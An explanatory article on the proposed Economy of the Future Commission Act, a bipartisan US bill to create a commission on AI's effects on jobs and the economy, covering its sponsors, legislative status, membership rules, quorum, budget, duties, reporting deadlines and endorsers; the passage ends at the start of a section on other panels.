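# The Economy of the Future Commission Act: the Warner–Rounds proposal for a commission on AI, jobs and the economy

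## The bill, its sponsors and where it stands

The Economy of the Future Commission Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would create a temporary commission to recommend laws on the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced it on 11 March 2026 as S. 4046. In April, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, both from California, introduced a companion bill with the same purpose in the House, H.R. 8345. Neither bill has become law.

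A congressional commission is a temporary body that Congress sets up, usually by law, to study a subject and give advice. Such a body, like the well-known 9/11 Commission, can hold hearings and publish findings, but it cannot legislate. The one in S. 4046 would combine sitting members of Congress with outside experts and deliver its final report within 13 months of enactment. According to the announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers*, the report would cover AI education and workforce training, reskilling (training a worker for a different job or for much-changed tasks), unemployment insurance, taxation, and American leadership in industries such as technology and manufacturing. The bill itself changes none of these policies. Giving displaced workers larger benefits or training places would require further laws,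 which Congress would not be obliged to pass.

The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce is a private body with a similar subject, separate from the commission proposed in the bill. Gina Raimondo, a former Secretary of Commerce, and Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House, co-chair it, and two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host it. Its members plan to spend about a year writing policy "playbooks" for several possible AI futures.

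### The sponsors and their reasons

Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Rounds co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators who follow the technology. In their statements on the day they introduced the bill, Warner spoke mainly of workers and of "whether we are prepared" for changes he treated as certain, while Rounds began with rivalry between countries: "American dominance in AI is a matter of both economic and national security." The bill addresses both concerns, which helps explain why its topics extend well beyond employment, to matters such as the electricity that data centres need.

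Jacobs described the worry behind the bill most directly. In the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026), she described young people as "absolutely terrified" of losing their jobs to AI and of holding degrees that no longer count for anything. She added that Congress needs to understand whether these fears are well founded. Her position is more open than Warner's, and the difference affects the commission's purpose. If large disruption is certain, the commission's main work is to choose remedies; otherwise, it must first find out how much there is to remedy.

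Warner, who leads the commission bill, has also pursued other measures on AI and work. In November 2025 he introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI. The Investing in American Workers Act followed a month later and would use the tax code to encourage employers to pay for training that leads to a recognised credential. In March 2026 he urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on AI and work. He evidently sees better data and immediate policy changes as compatible with a commission.

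### Adoption, exposure and displacement

Under S. 4046, the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), the commission would develop recommendations on "economic changes caused by the adoption of artificial intelligence". The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law but does not define adoption. In ordinary use, AI adoption means the use of AI by firms, governments and other organisations, as distinct from what AI can do. Adoption can come years after the capability, because an employer has to buy a system, fit it into existing work and trust the results.

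Adoption, exposure and displacement are easy to confuse. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work.

If a dental receptionist's job consists of ten tasks of equal size, and AI could do or speed up six of them, such as booking appointments, sending reminders and filling in insurance forms, the job's exposure is 60 per cent. The figure is the same at a practice that has never bought any AI, because exposure depends on the tasks and the technology, not on what the employer has done. If a practice with two receptionists installs a system that answers the telephone and books appointments, that is adoption but not displacement. Displacement occurs if the practice dismisses one of the receptionists, or if one retires and the practice leaves the post empty when it would otherwise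 have hired someone. A count of layoffs would miss the second case. Easier booking could also bring in more patients, and the practice might keep both receptionists, who would then spend their day helping people at the desk.

High exposure therefore does not by itself mean job loss, which also depends on how many employers adopt the technology and what they then do with their staff. The bill would have the commission estimate changes in employment due to adoption, a broader measure than displacement because it also includes any jobs that adoption adds.

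### The record in Congress

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to one or more committees that handle its subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. To become law, a bill must pass both the House and the Senate in identical form, and Senate rules usually require 60 of the 100 senators to agree before a contested bill can come to a final vote. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

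The U.S. Senate record shows that S. 4046 was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, with Rounds as the only cosponsor. In June 2026, *S. 4046 (119th)*, a page on the bill-tracking site Policy Soup, still listed the bill as "introduced", the first stage, with one cosponsor.

The House bill had made no more progress by then. Its official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 16 April, but Obernolte and Jacobs did not announce the bill until 21 April, so accounts differ on when it began. It went first to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and also to the committees on Education and Workforce, Energy and Commerce, Oversight and Government Reform, and Transportation and Infrastructure. Each committee has a claim on the provisions within its remit, so the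 bill has more chairs to satisfy than it would with a single referral. Congress Docket's tracker, *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, showed no action after the referral as of June.

The bill was not referred to Senate Finance or House Ways and Means, which write tax law and oversee unemployment insurance, presumably because it would only set up a commission and would not change taxes or benefits directly. Both committees would receive the final report, however, and any commission proposals on taxes or unemployment insurance would have to go through them. Easy passage of the bill would therefore be little indication of whether Congress would adopt the commission's most expensive recommendations.

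The House Science Committee advanced ten AI bills on 25 June, but H.R. 8345 is not on the list that Representative Emilia Sykes's office published in *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment* (2026). The listed bill closest in subject is H.R. 9334, the Workforce for Artificial Intelligence Trust Act. Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, amended it to expand federal research into how AI affects jobs, local economies and consumer costs, so the committee was evidently willing to support more study of AI and employment. The committee, which has primary responsibility for H.R. 8345, gave priority to ten other bills, though this does not amount to a vote against the commission.

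A small bill can also become law as part of a larger one. Congress often adds measures with little connection to defence to the annual defence authorization, and in 2018 it used that bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The tracker entries from June do not show the Warner–Rounds text attached to another bill.

The bill has little time left, because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors could reintroduce the same text, but the new bill would get a new number and start over with a new committee referral. The commission's reporting deadlines run from the date of enactment, so they would be later too.

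### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats will control the Congress that could take up a reintroduced bill. They won both chambers on 3 November and will hold both for the first time since 2023, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and an Associated Press estimate gave them about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa (2026) in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

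These majorities let Democrats set the agenda, because the majority party chairs the committees, including Senate Commerce and House Science, and so largely decides which bills receive a hearing. But Democrats cannot legislate alone, since they remain short of 60 votes in the Senate and of the two-thirds in either chamber needed to override a veto by President Donald Trump. A bill with Republican sponsors in both chambers therefore has an advantage. The elections also shifted the likely balance of the commission itself, because the leaders of the two majorities would together choose six of its ten voting members. Republicans would make those choices under the present Congress, and Democrats would make them from January.

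The bill's lead sponsors all appear to have won reelection. Warner won a fourth term in Virginia, which he says will be his last (Pope, *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*, 2026). Rounds, with Trump's backing, won a third term against an independent, Brian Bengs (Associated Press, *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota*, 2026). Obernolte won an unexpectedly close race, the last congressional contest in California to be decided (Miller, *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, 2026). He will be one of only four Republicans among the state's 52 representatives. Jacobs probably won too, since Democrats took all five seats in the San Diego region, which she represents (Horton, *How Democrats took over San Diego's congressional delegation*, 2026). The bill could therefore return in January with a Democratic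 and a Republican sponsor in each chamber, though Obernolte would now be in the minority.

AI also mattered to voters. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one afraid of losing a job. The polls are evidence of pressure on Congress to act on AI, but much weaker evidence of demand for a commission on employment.

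### The proposal for a Senate select committee

Since the elections, Senate Democrats have been discussing other new bodies. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer of New York, who leads the party in the Senate, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is competing with Schumer to become majority leader. Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and should consider a select committee with the power and resources to keep pace with it (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee in September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

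A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject, alongside its permanent committees. The Senate can set one up by its own vote, without the House or the president, and could do so within days of convening. The commission needs an act of Congress before it can appoint anyone. But a select committee would consist only of senators, while the commission would give votes to House members and outside specialists.

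The select committee and the commission would also cover different subjects. Hickenlooper wrote that AI is removing "the first rung of the traditional career ladder" for young people, but the measures the letter proposes for the new leader's first day concern outside evaluation of AI models, cyber and biological risks, and the accountability of AI companies. None deals with retraining, unemployment insurance or taxes. The committee could therefore work alongside the commission without duplicating it, although the two would compete for the attention of the same senators.

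Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, which Giella (2026) summarised in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The committee would draw on a range of experts and develop AI legislation across the permanent committees' areas. Van Hollen also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995, and wants new laws to aim for economic security and workplace protections, among other things. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation that would address the risks to workers, among others. The outcome of their contest matters for S. 4046 because the majority leader would appoint three of the commission's members and controls the Senate's timetable.

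Hickok and Rotenberg care more about how the body works than what type it is. They fault Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023, when he was majority leader, and want the next leader to hold the debate in public. The private meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, led to a 2024 roadmap that already named AI's effects on the workforce as a priority for Congress.

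## How the commission would work

Congress has no standard design for a commission. Legislators decide the membership, powers and working rules each time, and the resulting commissions are often "quite different from one another" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*, S. 4046 copies its rules on meetings, voting, powers and staff from the 2018 law that created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy against cyberattacks. The membership, duties and reports are specific to this bill.

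### Members

The commission would belong to the legislative branch and have 14 members, ten of them voting. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint three voting members each, and the two minority leaders would appoint two each. Each leader would have to choose exactly one sitting member of their own chamber and fill their remaining places from outside Congress, for a total of four members of Congress and six outside experts. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* incorrectly described a body of "10 members of Congress" who would then appoint the others.

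Each outside expert would need national recognition in at least one of four fields: AI technology, education, workforce retraining or taxation. The experts need not cover all four fields between them, so all six could be AI engineers. The list omits labour economics and unemployment insurance, although the commission would have to estimate changes in employment and recommend changes to unemployment insurance. A labour economist could still qualify through work on retraining or taxes. The bill reserves no seats for trade unions or employers.

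The four members of Congress would have to come from a list of 12 committees, six in each chamber, covering armed services, commerce, education and labour, taxation, homeland security, and appropriations. The bill itself did not go to the two tax committees. The leaders "shall endeavor" to have all 12 committees represented, which would be hard with four members. It would be especially hard in the House, where a member of Appropriations, Energy and Commerce or Ways and Means does not usually sit on either of the other two.

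The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would be nonvoting members. The Solarium Commission also included both legislators and executive officials, and the Justice Department (2020) advised that the officials should act "with one unified voice" under the executive's supervision and keep the executive's information confidential. If the same advice applied here, the four deputies would present the administration's position rather than their own. They could still help the commission find and understand their departments' data and programmes.

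### Votes

S. 4046 does not divide the seats by party, but congressional leaders normally appoint people aligned with their own party. If they did so here, a party that led both chambers would choose six of the ten voting members and the other party would choose four. If each party led one chamber, each would choose five members, with its Speaker or majority leader choosing three and its minority leader in the other chamber choosing two.

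The House bill, H.R. 8345, would instead give each of the four leaders three appointments, for a total of 12 voting members. Each party would have six seats, regardless of which party controlled each chamber. The 12-member total also appears in Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 8345* (2026), a guide to writing to representatives.

| | S. 4046 | H.R. 8345 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 10 | 12 |
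| Sitting members of Congress | 4 | 4 |
| Outside experts | 6 | 8 |
| Nonvoting deputy secretaries | 4 | 4 |
| Votes if one party leads both chambers | 6 to 4 | 6 to 6 |
| Votes if control is split | 5 to 5 | 6 to 6 |
| Quorum | 7 | 7 |

Representative Jay Obernolte's office did not mention this difference when it announced the House bill as the companion to the Senate one. The November elections have since made the difference more important. The Senate text would give Democrats the six seats from January, so Republicans now have a reason to prefer the House version, and the bill would probably need some of their votes in the Senate. The two chambers would have to agree on one number.

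H.R. 8345 differs from the Senate text in two smaller ways. It adds the House Science Committee to the committees that can supply members and would receive the final report. It also drops the instruction to seek representation from every listed committee. The duties, powers, deadlines and budget are the same in both bills.

Both texts direct the commission to develop "consensus" recommendations, but neither defines the word. The commission would act by a majority of the members present and voting. Under the Senate text, six Democratic appointees could therefore adopt a final report over the objections of all four Republicans. If the appointees were split 5 to 5 or 6 to 6 and all of them voted, a majority would require at least one member to side with the other party's appointees. The House version would make agreement across parties more necessary, but the commission might then recommend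 little. Under either version, party totals are only a rough guide, since outside experts may vote more independently than politicians.

### The quorum

Seven members would have to attend before the commission could conduct business. If exactly seven voting members came, four votes could carry a resolution.

The bill leaves unclear whether the deputy secretaries count towards the quorum of seven. They are nonvoting members, and the quorum is "7 members of the Commission", so read literally, they count. If only voting members counted, the six Democratic appointees would be one short of a quorum, and the four Republicans could block business by staying away together. If deputy secretaries counted, the six would need only one of them present, although all four would work for President Trump and might stay away too. Counting them would also allow three voting members and four deputy secretaries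 to form a quorum, and two votes could then carry a recommendation.

Resigning in protest could be less effective than staying away, because if a seat fell vacant more than 45 days after enactment, the quorum would become a majority of the remaining members. If one of the four Republicans resigned and only voting members counted, the quorum would drop from seven to five of the remaining nine, and the six Democrats could continue on their own. If the deputy secretaries also counted, the quorum would stay at seven, a majority of the remaining 13.

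### Co-chairs and subpoenas

The four congressional leaders would jointly select two co-chairs from among the commission's members. The co-chairs would have to be either a Democratic senator and a Republican representative or a Republican senator and a Democratic representative. Each leader would appoint only one sitting legislator, presumably from their own party, so only two pairs of members would be eligible.

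The co-chair arrangement would limit what a 6 to 4 majority could do. The co-chairs would call every meeting after the first, hire the staff director and other staff, and request information from federal agencies. The bill gives these powers to the co-chairs together, so each could probably block the other. The majority would have the votes to adopt recommendations, but it would need the other party's co-chair to help call the meeting and agree on the staff who draft them. The bill sets no deadline for choosing the co-chairs and provides no way to break a deadlock among the leaders. Without co-chairs, the commission could hold its first meeting, but nobody could call a second.

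Both co-chairs would also have to sign any subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, so either could block one. A witness who refused to comply could be prosecuted under the law that covers defiance of congressional subpoenas. The power could be useful for measuring AI's effect on jobs, because much of the relevant evidence is private. The commission could demand an employer's internal analysis of a round of layoffs, or an AI company's figures on how businesses use its models. Companies would probably resist such demands. Only two members would be needed to hear testimony.

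Federal agencies would have to supply information on request, but only "to the extent authorized by law". The bill does not override existing confidentiality rules, such as those that protect individual tax returns.

### Conflicts of interest and gifts

A congressional leader could not appoint anyone with a "personal or financial interest" in how the commission carries out its work. Read strictly, this rule would exclude almost everyone with relevant expertise. The commission's duties extend to research funding, education, energy and taxation, so an AI company executive, a senator who owns technology shares and a professor whose university wants cheaper computing would all have an interest in them.

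On a looser reading, the rule would exclude only people who stood to gain directly from a particular recommendation, such as the owner of a company that sells the kind of training course the commission is reviewing. The sponsors appear to intend something like this. Senator Mark Warner's office said that the commission would include "leading experts from industry", and its list of endorsers includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Workday, as well as several universities. These endorsers may not be seeking seats, but a strict rule would make it difficult to give industry a serious role. The bill does not define an interest, require members to disclose their holdings or assign anyone to enforce the rule, so in practice the four leaders would decide how strict it is.

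Members and staff could not accept gifts given because of their service. The commission itself could accept services and property from outside the federal government, but not money. An AI company could, for example, offer free software, office space or the time of the company's analysts. Such help might be worth a great deal to a small organisation, and the bill does not require the commission to publish a list of what it accepts.

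### Public access

S. 4046 would exempt the commission from two transparency laws. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs groups that give the government outside policy advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) explains. It generally requires these groups to hold open meetings and make their papers available. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records. That act applies to executive agencies and not to Congress, so for a commission in the legislative branch, the exemption may do little more than confirm that the act doesn't apply.

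The commission could still hold public hearings and publish its evidence. An employer might discuss planned job cuts more frankly in private, and a senator might find it easier to compromise. But Hickok and Rotenberg's objection to the Senate's private AI forums would apply equally to a commission that met privately, and outsiders would find it hard to check how it reached its estimates.

### Money and staff

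The bill would itself provide $5.25 million through a mandatory appropriation, so the commission could start work as soon as it had members, without waiting for Congress to pass the annual spending bills. The money would remain available until the commission closed, about 17 months after enactment if it met its deadlines.

The budget averages about $309,000 a month over 17 months. If each employee cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, that would cover about 18 people, with nothing left for travel, data or outside research. Agencies could also lend employees free of charge. Outside experts on the commission could receive a daily fee, but members of Congress and officials would get no extra pay.

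The funding may have a flaw. A separate clause lets the commission sign contracts only to the extent that "appropriation Acts" provide the money in advance. That phrase usually refers to the annual spending laws, and it is unclear whether the $5.25 million from the commission's own founding law would count. If it did not, the commission could hire economists but might have difficulty paying a research institute to build its employment model. Congress could fix this by changing a few words in the bill.

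### Duties

Beyond the commission's general duty to respond to the economic effects of AI adoption, the bill names 14 subjects. Four of them are close to the worries about employment that the sponsors describe:

- government data, research and measurement;
- workforce development programmes;
- education, from kindergarten through technical training to university;
- social safety net programmes and support for workers.

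The commission would have to evaluate as well as make recommendations in these four areas, but the drafting leaves it unclear what it would evaluate. The U.S. Senate text refers to the effectiveness of AI adoption "for" workforce development programmes. Read literally, this means assessing whether AI helps a job centre do its work. The bill does not expressly require the commission to assess whether the centre's courses help people who have lost jobs to AI, which has more bearing on what Congress should spend. The commission could examine this under its general duty, and could hardly make sensible recommendations on reskilling without doing so.

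The other ten subjects extend well beyond jobs. The commission would propose standards for judging AI adoption across federal agencies, including the training that federal employees need. It would also consider the use of AI-enabled robots in industry and in government outside the Defense Department, and the merits of open-source and open-weight models for smaller businesses and for government. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. An open-source model usually comes with its code as well.

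Three subjects deal with research: a possible national strategy for federal investment in AI research, partnerships that would give universities and small businesses access to private companies' computing and data, and laboratories that researchers could operate through the cloud. Two more deal with manufacturing: how to develop and spread AI-related production technology, partly through an existing federal programme for manufacturers, and how to overcome supply problems in fields such as robotics. The last two are safety rules for autonomous vehicles on land, in the air and at sea, and the electricity that the AI industry and its data centres need.

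Other bodies could take on some of these subjects. The *National Commission on Robotics Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed in June, would create a separate commission for robotics. It went to the same Senate committee as S. 4046. The long list of subjects in S. 4046 may help it attract votes from members who care mainly about energy or manufacturing, but it would also divide the attention of a small staff. The bill does not rank its 14 subjects, and months spent on drone safety and power lines would leave less time for unemployment insurance.

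### The two reports

The commission would have to issue an interim report to the public within seven months of enactment. It must contain:

- initial estimates of the changes in employment due to AI adoption, 5 and 10 years after enactment, by six-digit NAICS code, with the commission's level of confidence in them;
- estimates of federal revenue for tax years beginning 5 and 10 years after enactment, with commentary on whether AI adoption is likely to increase or decrease revenue in each period;
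- a description of high-quality, free resources from which the public can learn about AI and its possible effects on the global economy.

The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) sorts workplaces by industry, not occupation, and its most detailed codes have six digits. Dental practices, for example, have a single code that covers dentists, hygienists and receptionists. If receptionists lost work but practices hired more hygienists, an estimate for that code could show little change. Probably no one can make such detailed forecasts reliably, but the commission could meet the requirement by publishing figures and stating that it had low confidence in them.

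The requirement on revenue is easier to meet. The Congressional Budget Office already projects federal revenue about ten years ahead, and the commission could start from those projections. It would have to discuss whether AI adoption is likely to raise or lower revenue, but it wouldn't have to estimate by how much.

The final report, due within 13 months of enactment, must include legislative recommendations in five areas: AI education, employee reskilling, unemployment insurance, taxation, and global competitiveness in key industries such as technology and manufacturing. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office lists only the first four. It also leaves out the two appropriations committees, which would also receive the report.

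These five areas do not match the 14 subjects in the commission's list of duties. The final report must cover taxation, which is not one of the 14. It does not have to cover energy, autonomous vehicles or open-weight models, which are among the 14, but the commission would presumably include them anyway. The bill describes the employment estimates in the interim report as "initial" but does not require a second set. The commission could therefore base its final recommendations on forecasts that were already six months old, a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

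Only the interim report must go to the public. The commission would send the final report to the 12 committees and to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education. It could use its last months to circulate the report more widely and testify about it, and almost certainly would, but the bill does not require it to.

### A worked calendar

The deadlines for appointments, the first meeting and both reports run from the day the bill becomes law. The calendar below shows the dates if the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and everyone used all the time available. Its last two dates depend on when the commission submits its final report.

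| Latest date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2027 | Leaders appoint the members | 45 days after enactment |
| 30 April 2027 | The commission holds its first meeting | 60 days after enactment |
| 1 October 2027 | It publishes the interim report | 7 months after enactment |
| 1 April 2028 | It submits the final report | 13 months after enactment |
| 31 May 2028 | The four departments submit assessments | 60 days after the final report |
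| 29 July 2028 | The commission closes | Last day of a 120-day period that begins with the final report |

The estimates would look ahead to March 2032 and March 2037. On this timetable, the commission would have five months between its first meeting and its interim report to hire staff, obtain data and produce a forecast for every industry. Late appointments would shorten this period because the report's deadline would not move. If the leaders took until July to name the members, for example, about three months would remain. The bill sets no penalty for missing a deadline. A late final report would postpone the commission's closing date but would not increase its funding.

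After the final report, the bill requires a response only from the four departments, each of which must send the committees its own assessment. These assessments would put the administration's agreement or disagreement on record. Congress would not have to hold a hearing, draft a bill or take a vote. That is usual for what the Congressional Research Service calls policy commissions, which study a problem and typically report findings and recommendations.

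Each proposal would have to start as an ordinary bill. The final report would be due on 1 April 2028, leaving the Congress elected in 2026 about nine months to pass anything, and a presidential election campaign would take up much of that time. The commission would close more than three months before the election, so its members and staff would no longer be there to defend or revise their proposals when the next Congress met.

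## The case for starting with a commission

The sponsors want legislators and experts to agree on a package before Congress tries to pass the parts. They argue, roughly, that AI will change most of the economy but nobody yet knows how, that the remedies belong to committees that seldom work together, and that laws on such a subject last only if both parties accept them. Each claim has some merit. But the commission could not legislate and would take 13 months to report, which may seem slow for a problem its sponsors call urgent. That timeline also fits awkwardly with Warner's own view of how soon the damage will come.

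### How much AI will change, and how soon

The sponsors expect AI to change the whole economy. Obernolte said that AI "will reshape every sector of our economy" (Representative Sara Jacobs's office, *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026), and Warner has said almost the same. In November 2025, Warner warned that unemployment among recent college graduates, then 9.3 per cent, could reach 25 per cent within two to three years (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026, his figure was 30 per cent (Big Technology, *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*). In April, he expected graduate unemployment to reach that rate within two years (Semafor, *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'*, 2026).

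Warner draws heavily on what employers tell him. One law firm has stopped taking on first-year associates until it sees how AI works out. Another firm has cut its back office from 23 people to three, and some large companies have halved or ended their internships. He says most chief executives play down the losses in public because they fear the news would "freak people out".

A senator can hear about such decisions long before they appear in statistics. But the firms are few and unnamed, and neither interview includes a calculation to support the 30 per cent figure. The national unemployment rate was 4.4 per cent when Warner spoke to Big Technology. Graduate hiring had slowed, but WTOP's *What kind of impact is AI having on jobs right now* (2026) reported that no one really knew whether AI was the cause.

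The forecast also creates a timing problem for the bill. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the commission's final report would be due in April 2028, just as the forecast's two years ended and graduate unemployment reached the predicted 30 per cent. Congress would still have to pass legislation. Warner seems aware of the problem, as he called the commission and his bill on reporting AI layoffs "small incremental steps" and admitted that the moment might demand far more. In February he had given a looser range for the disruption, two to seven years, in remarks published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). A commission makes much more sense if the disruption takes closer to seven years.

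### What Congress would need to find out

Jacobs wants the commission to establish "how and when AI will reshape the labor market". Josh New of the AI policy group SeedAI, which endorsed the bill, says there are "far more questions than answers". A year earlier, the National Academies' expert panel report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) had concluded that significant further advances in AI were highly likely but that experts disagreed about their details and timing.

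The gap in knowledge matters because the right remedy depends on the kind of loss. Unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job and have a recent record of earnings. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI system would usually qualify, but a graduate whom the same firm would once have hired usually would not. Much of what Warner describes is hiring that never happens, so if Congress raised unemployment benefits, the increase would not reach many of the people he worries about most.

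Warner is unsure about the remedies too. At the Semafor event he said that if the government offered only a traditional training programme, "we're going to screw it up". Partly to provoke a response, he suggested paying first-year college students to switch from business to nursing. Fortune (2026) reported that he has also asked industry for help, saying "We desperately need your input and ideas and suggestions". His uncertainty is a fair argument for bringing in other people before spending a great deal of money, since he is one of the senators most active on the subject.

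### Committees and parties

S. 4046 names 12 committees with a stake in the commission's work, which suggests that the subject is spread too widely for any one of them to handle. Ali Crawford of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes the country's workforce development system as "largely segmented" at a time when it needs to be coherent.

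Help for displaced workers, though, falls mainly to two committees in each chamber, not all 12. One handles most education and training law, and the other handles taxes, trade and unemployment insurance. A plan to tax AI companies and spend the money on retraining would need both, as would a plan to let people keep their benefits while they studied. The two committees in each chamber could negotiate such plans between themselves. Most of the other committees matter because the bill also covers subjects such as energy, manufacturing and autonomous vehicles.

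The House has already worked across committees on AI without needing a new law. In the previous Congress, a bipartisan task force on AI brought together 24 members from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. Obernolte and Lieu, a California Democrat, led it and have since introduced a broad AI bill together. But the task force included no senators and gave no seats to outside experts.

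The argument for bipartisan support is stronger. A training scheme takes years to build, because colleges have to hire teachers and employers have to learn to trust the certificates. If the next majority repeals the law, most of that effort is wasted. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls a bipartisan foundation "essential to building durable AI policy".

An episode in June 2026 showed how hard it is to lay such a foundation. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft AI bill, but the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Lieu, refused to support it. They wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A supporter of S. 4046 could reply that two members acting alone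 cannot commit their parties, and that a commission chosen by the four leaders would carry more weight. That seems right, but the leaders would not have to accept what their appointees agreed.

"Bipartisan" can also mean different things. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain AI companies, and another of pragmatists in both parties who want to speed up adoption. Warner is closer to the pragmatists. He called a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction "idiocy". If party leaders chose only members who thought like him, the commission could agree easily and still face opposition from progressive Democrats and populist Republicans in Congress.

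Warner says that when an issue seems too complicated, most members of Congress want to "punt on that". His observation can also be used against his own bill, because a commission would oblige at least four members to study the issue but give the other 531 a respectable reason to wait.

### Who endorsed the bill

Senator Mark Warner's office listed 24 endorsers when he and Rounds introduced the bill.

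| Group | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Workday |
| AI safety groups | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Universities and colleges | Leaders of George Mason, James Madison and Virginia Tech, the University of Virginia and Northern Virginia Community College; William & Mary; the National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities |
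| Think tanks and researchers | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), SeedAI, Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) Action Program, Third Way, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ali Crawford, Shalin Jyotishi |
| Employment and public service groups | Jobs for the Future, Partnership for Public Service, Society for Human Resource Management |

The list is broad but less national than it looks, because all six of the individual universities and colleges on it are in Virginia, Warner's state. No trade union is on the list, which adds to the criticism that industry would have too much influence over the commission.

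Google, IBM and Meta endorsed the proposal without publishing a statement. Microsoft praised a "proven, consensus-driven approach" that would support workers and long-term growth. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, spoke of preparing jobseekers and employers for changing work. Neither said what it would want the commission to recommend. Endorsing a study commits a company to little, and it could still fight a tax that the study proposed.

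The safety groups are more worried. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI calls the commission a first step and wants lawmakers to act "before advanced AI puts Americans' economic security at risk". Anne Kress, president of Northern Virginia Community College, says AI is already creating some jobs in the region and eliminating others, and her college needs to know which careers to prepare students for. The Partnership for Public Service cares most about the federal workforce, and the Society for Human Resource Management wants employers' views heard.

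Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives the clearest economic reason for a commission. He thinks AI could drive enormous growth but that the growth "isn't guaranteed to be inclusive", so many people may gain little or lose even if the economy produces far more. He therefore values a commission that brings together experts on taxation, technology and education.

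### Protecting workers and competing with other countries

Some supporters hardly mention hardship. They see a shortage of people who can use AI as no less a danger than AI displacing too many workers. Rounds said the commission would "help keep America ahead of our global competitors". ITIF wants recommendations that turn AI into a competitive advantage for American workers and businesses. Ylli Bajraktari, president of the SCSP Action Program, described workforce readiness as "a paramount national security priority".

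The two concerns often lead to the same policy. A course that teaches a laid-off clerk to maintain industrial robots helps both the clerk and the manufacturer. The concerns conflict when a policy protects people but slows adoption, or speeds up adoption but leaves some people worse off. A tax on AI companies, for instance, could pay for longer unemployment benefits, but it could also slow investment.

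Two of the endorsers have already begun this argument. The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, criticised a memo by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, for focusing mainly on shielding workers from disruption through retraining and a stronger safety net. The Center argued that government should also help businesses adopt AI, redesign jobs and move people into more productive work. It also listed heavy taxes on AI companies among the proposals of the alliance it opposes.

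The long list of endorsers is therefore good evidence that many groups want a commission, but not that they want the same laws. Under pressure to find consensus, the commission's members might well agree on courses and better statistics and avoid the hard questions about taxes and benefits.

### The panels already at work

Since the sponsors introduced the bill, three other panels have been working on many of the same issues. Warner and Rounds themselves lead the one that is furthest along.

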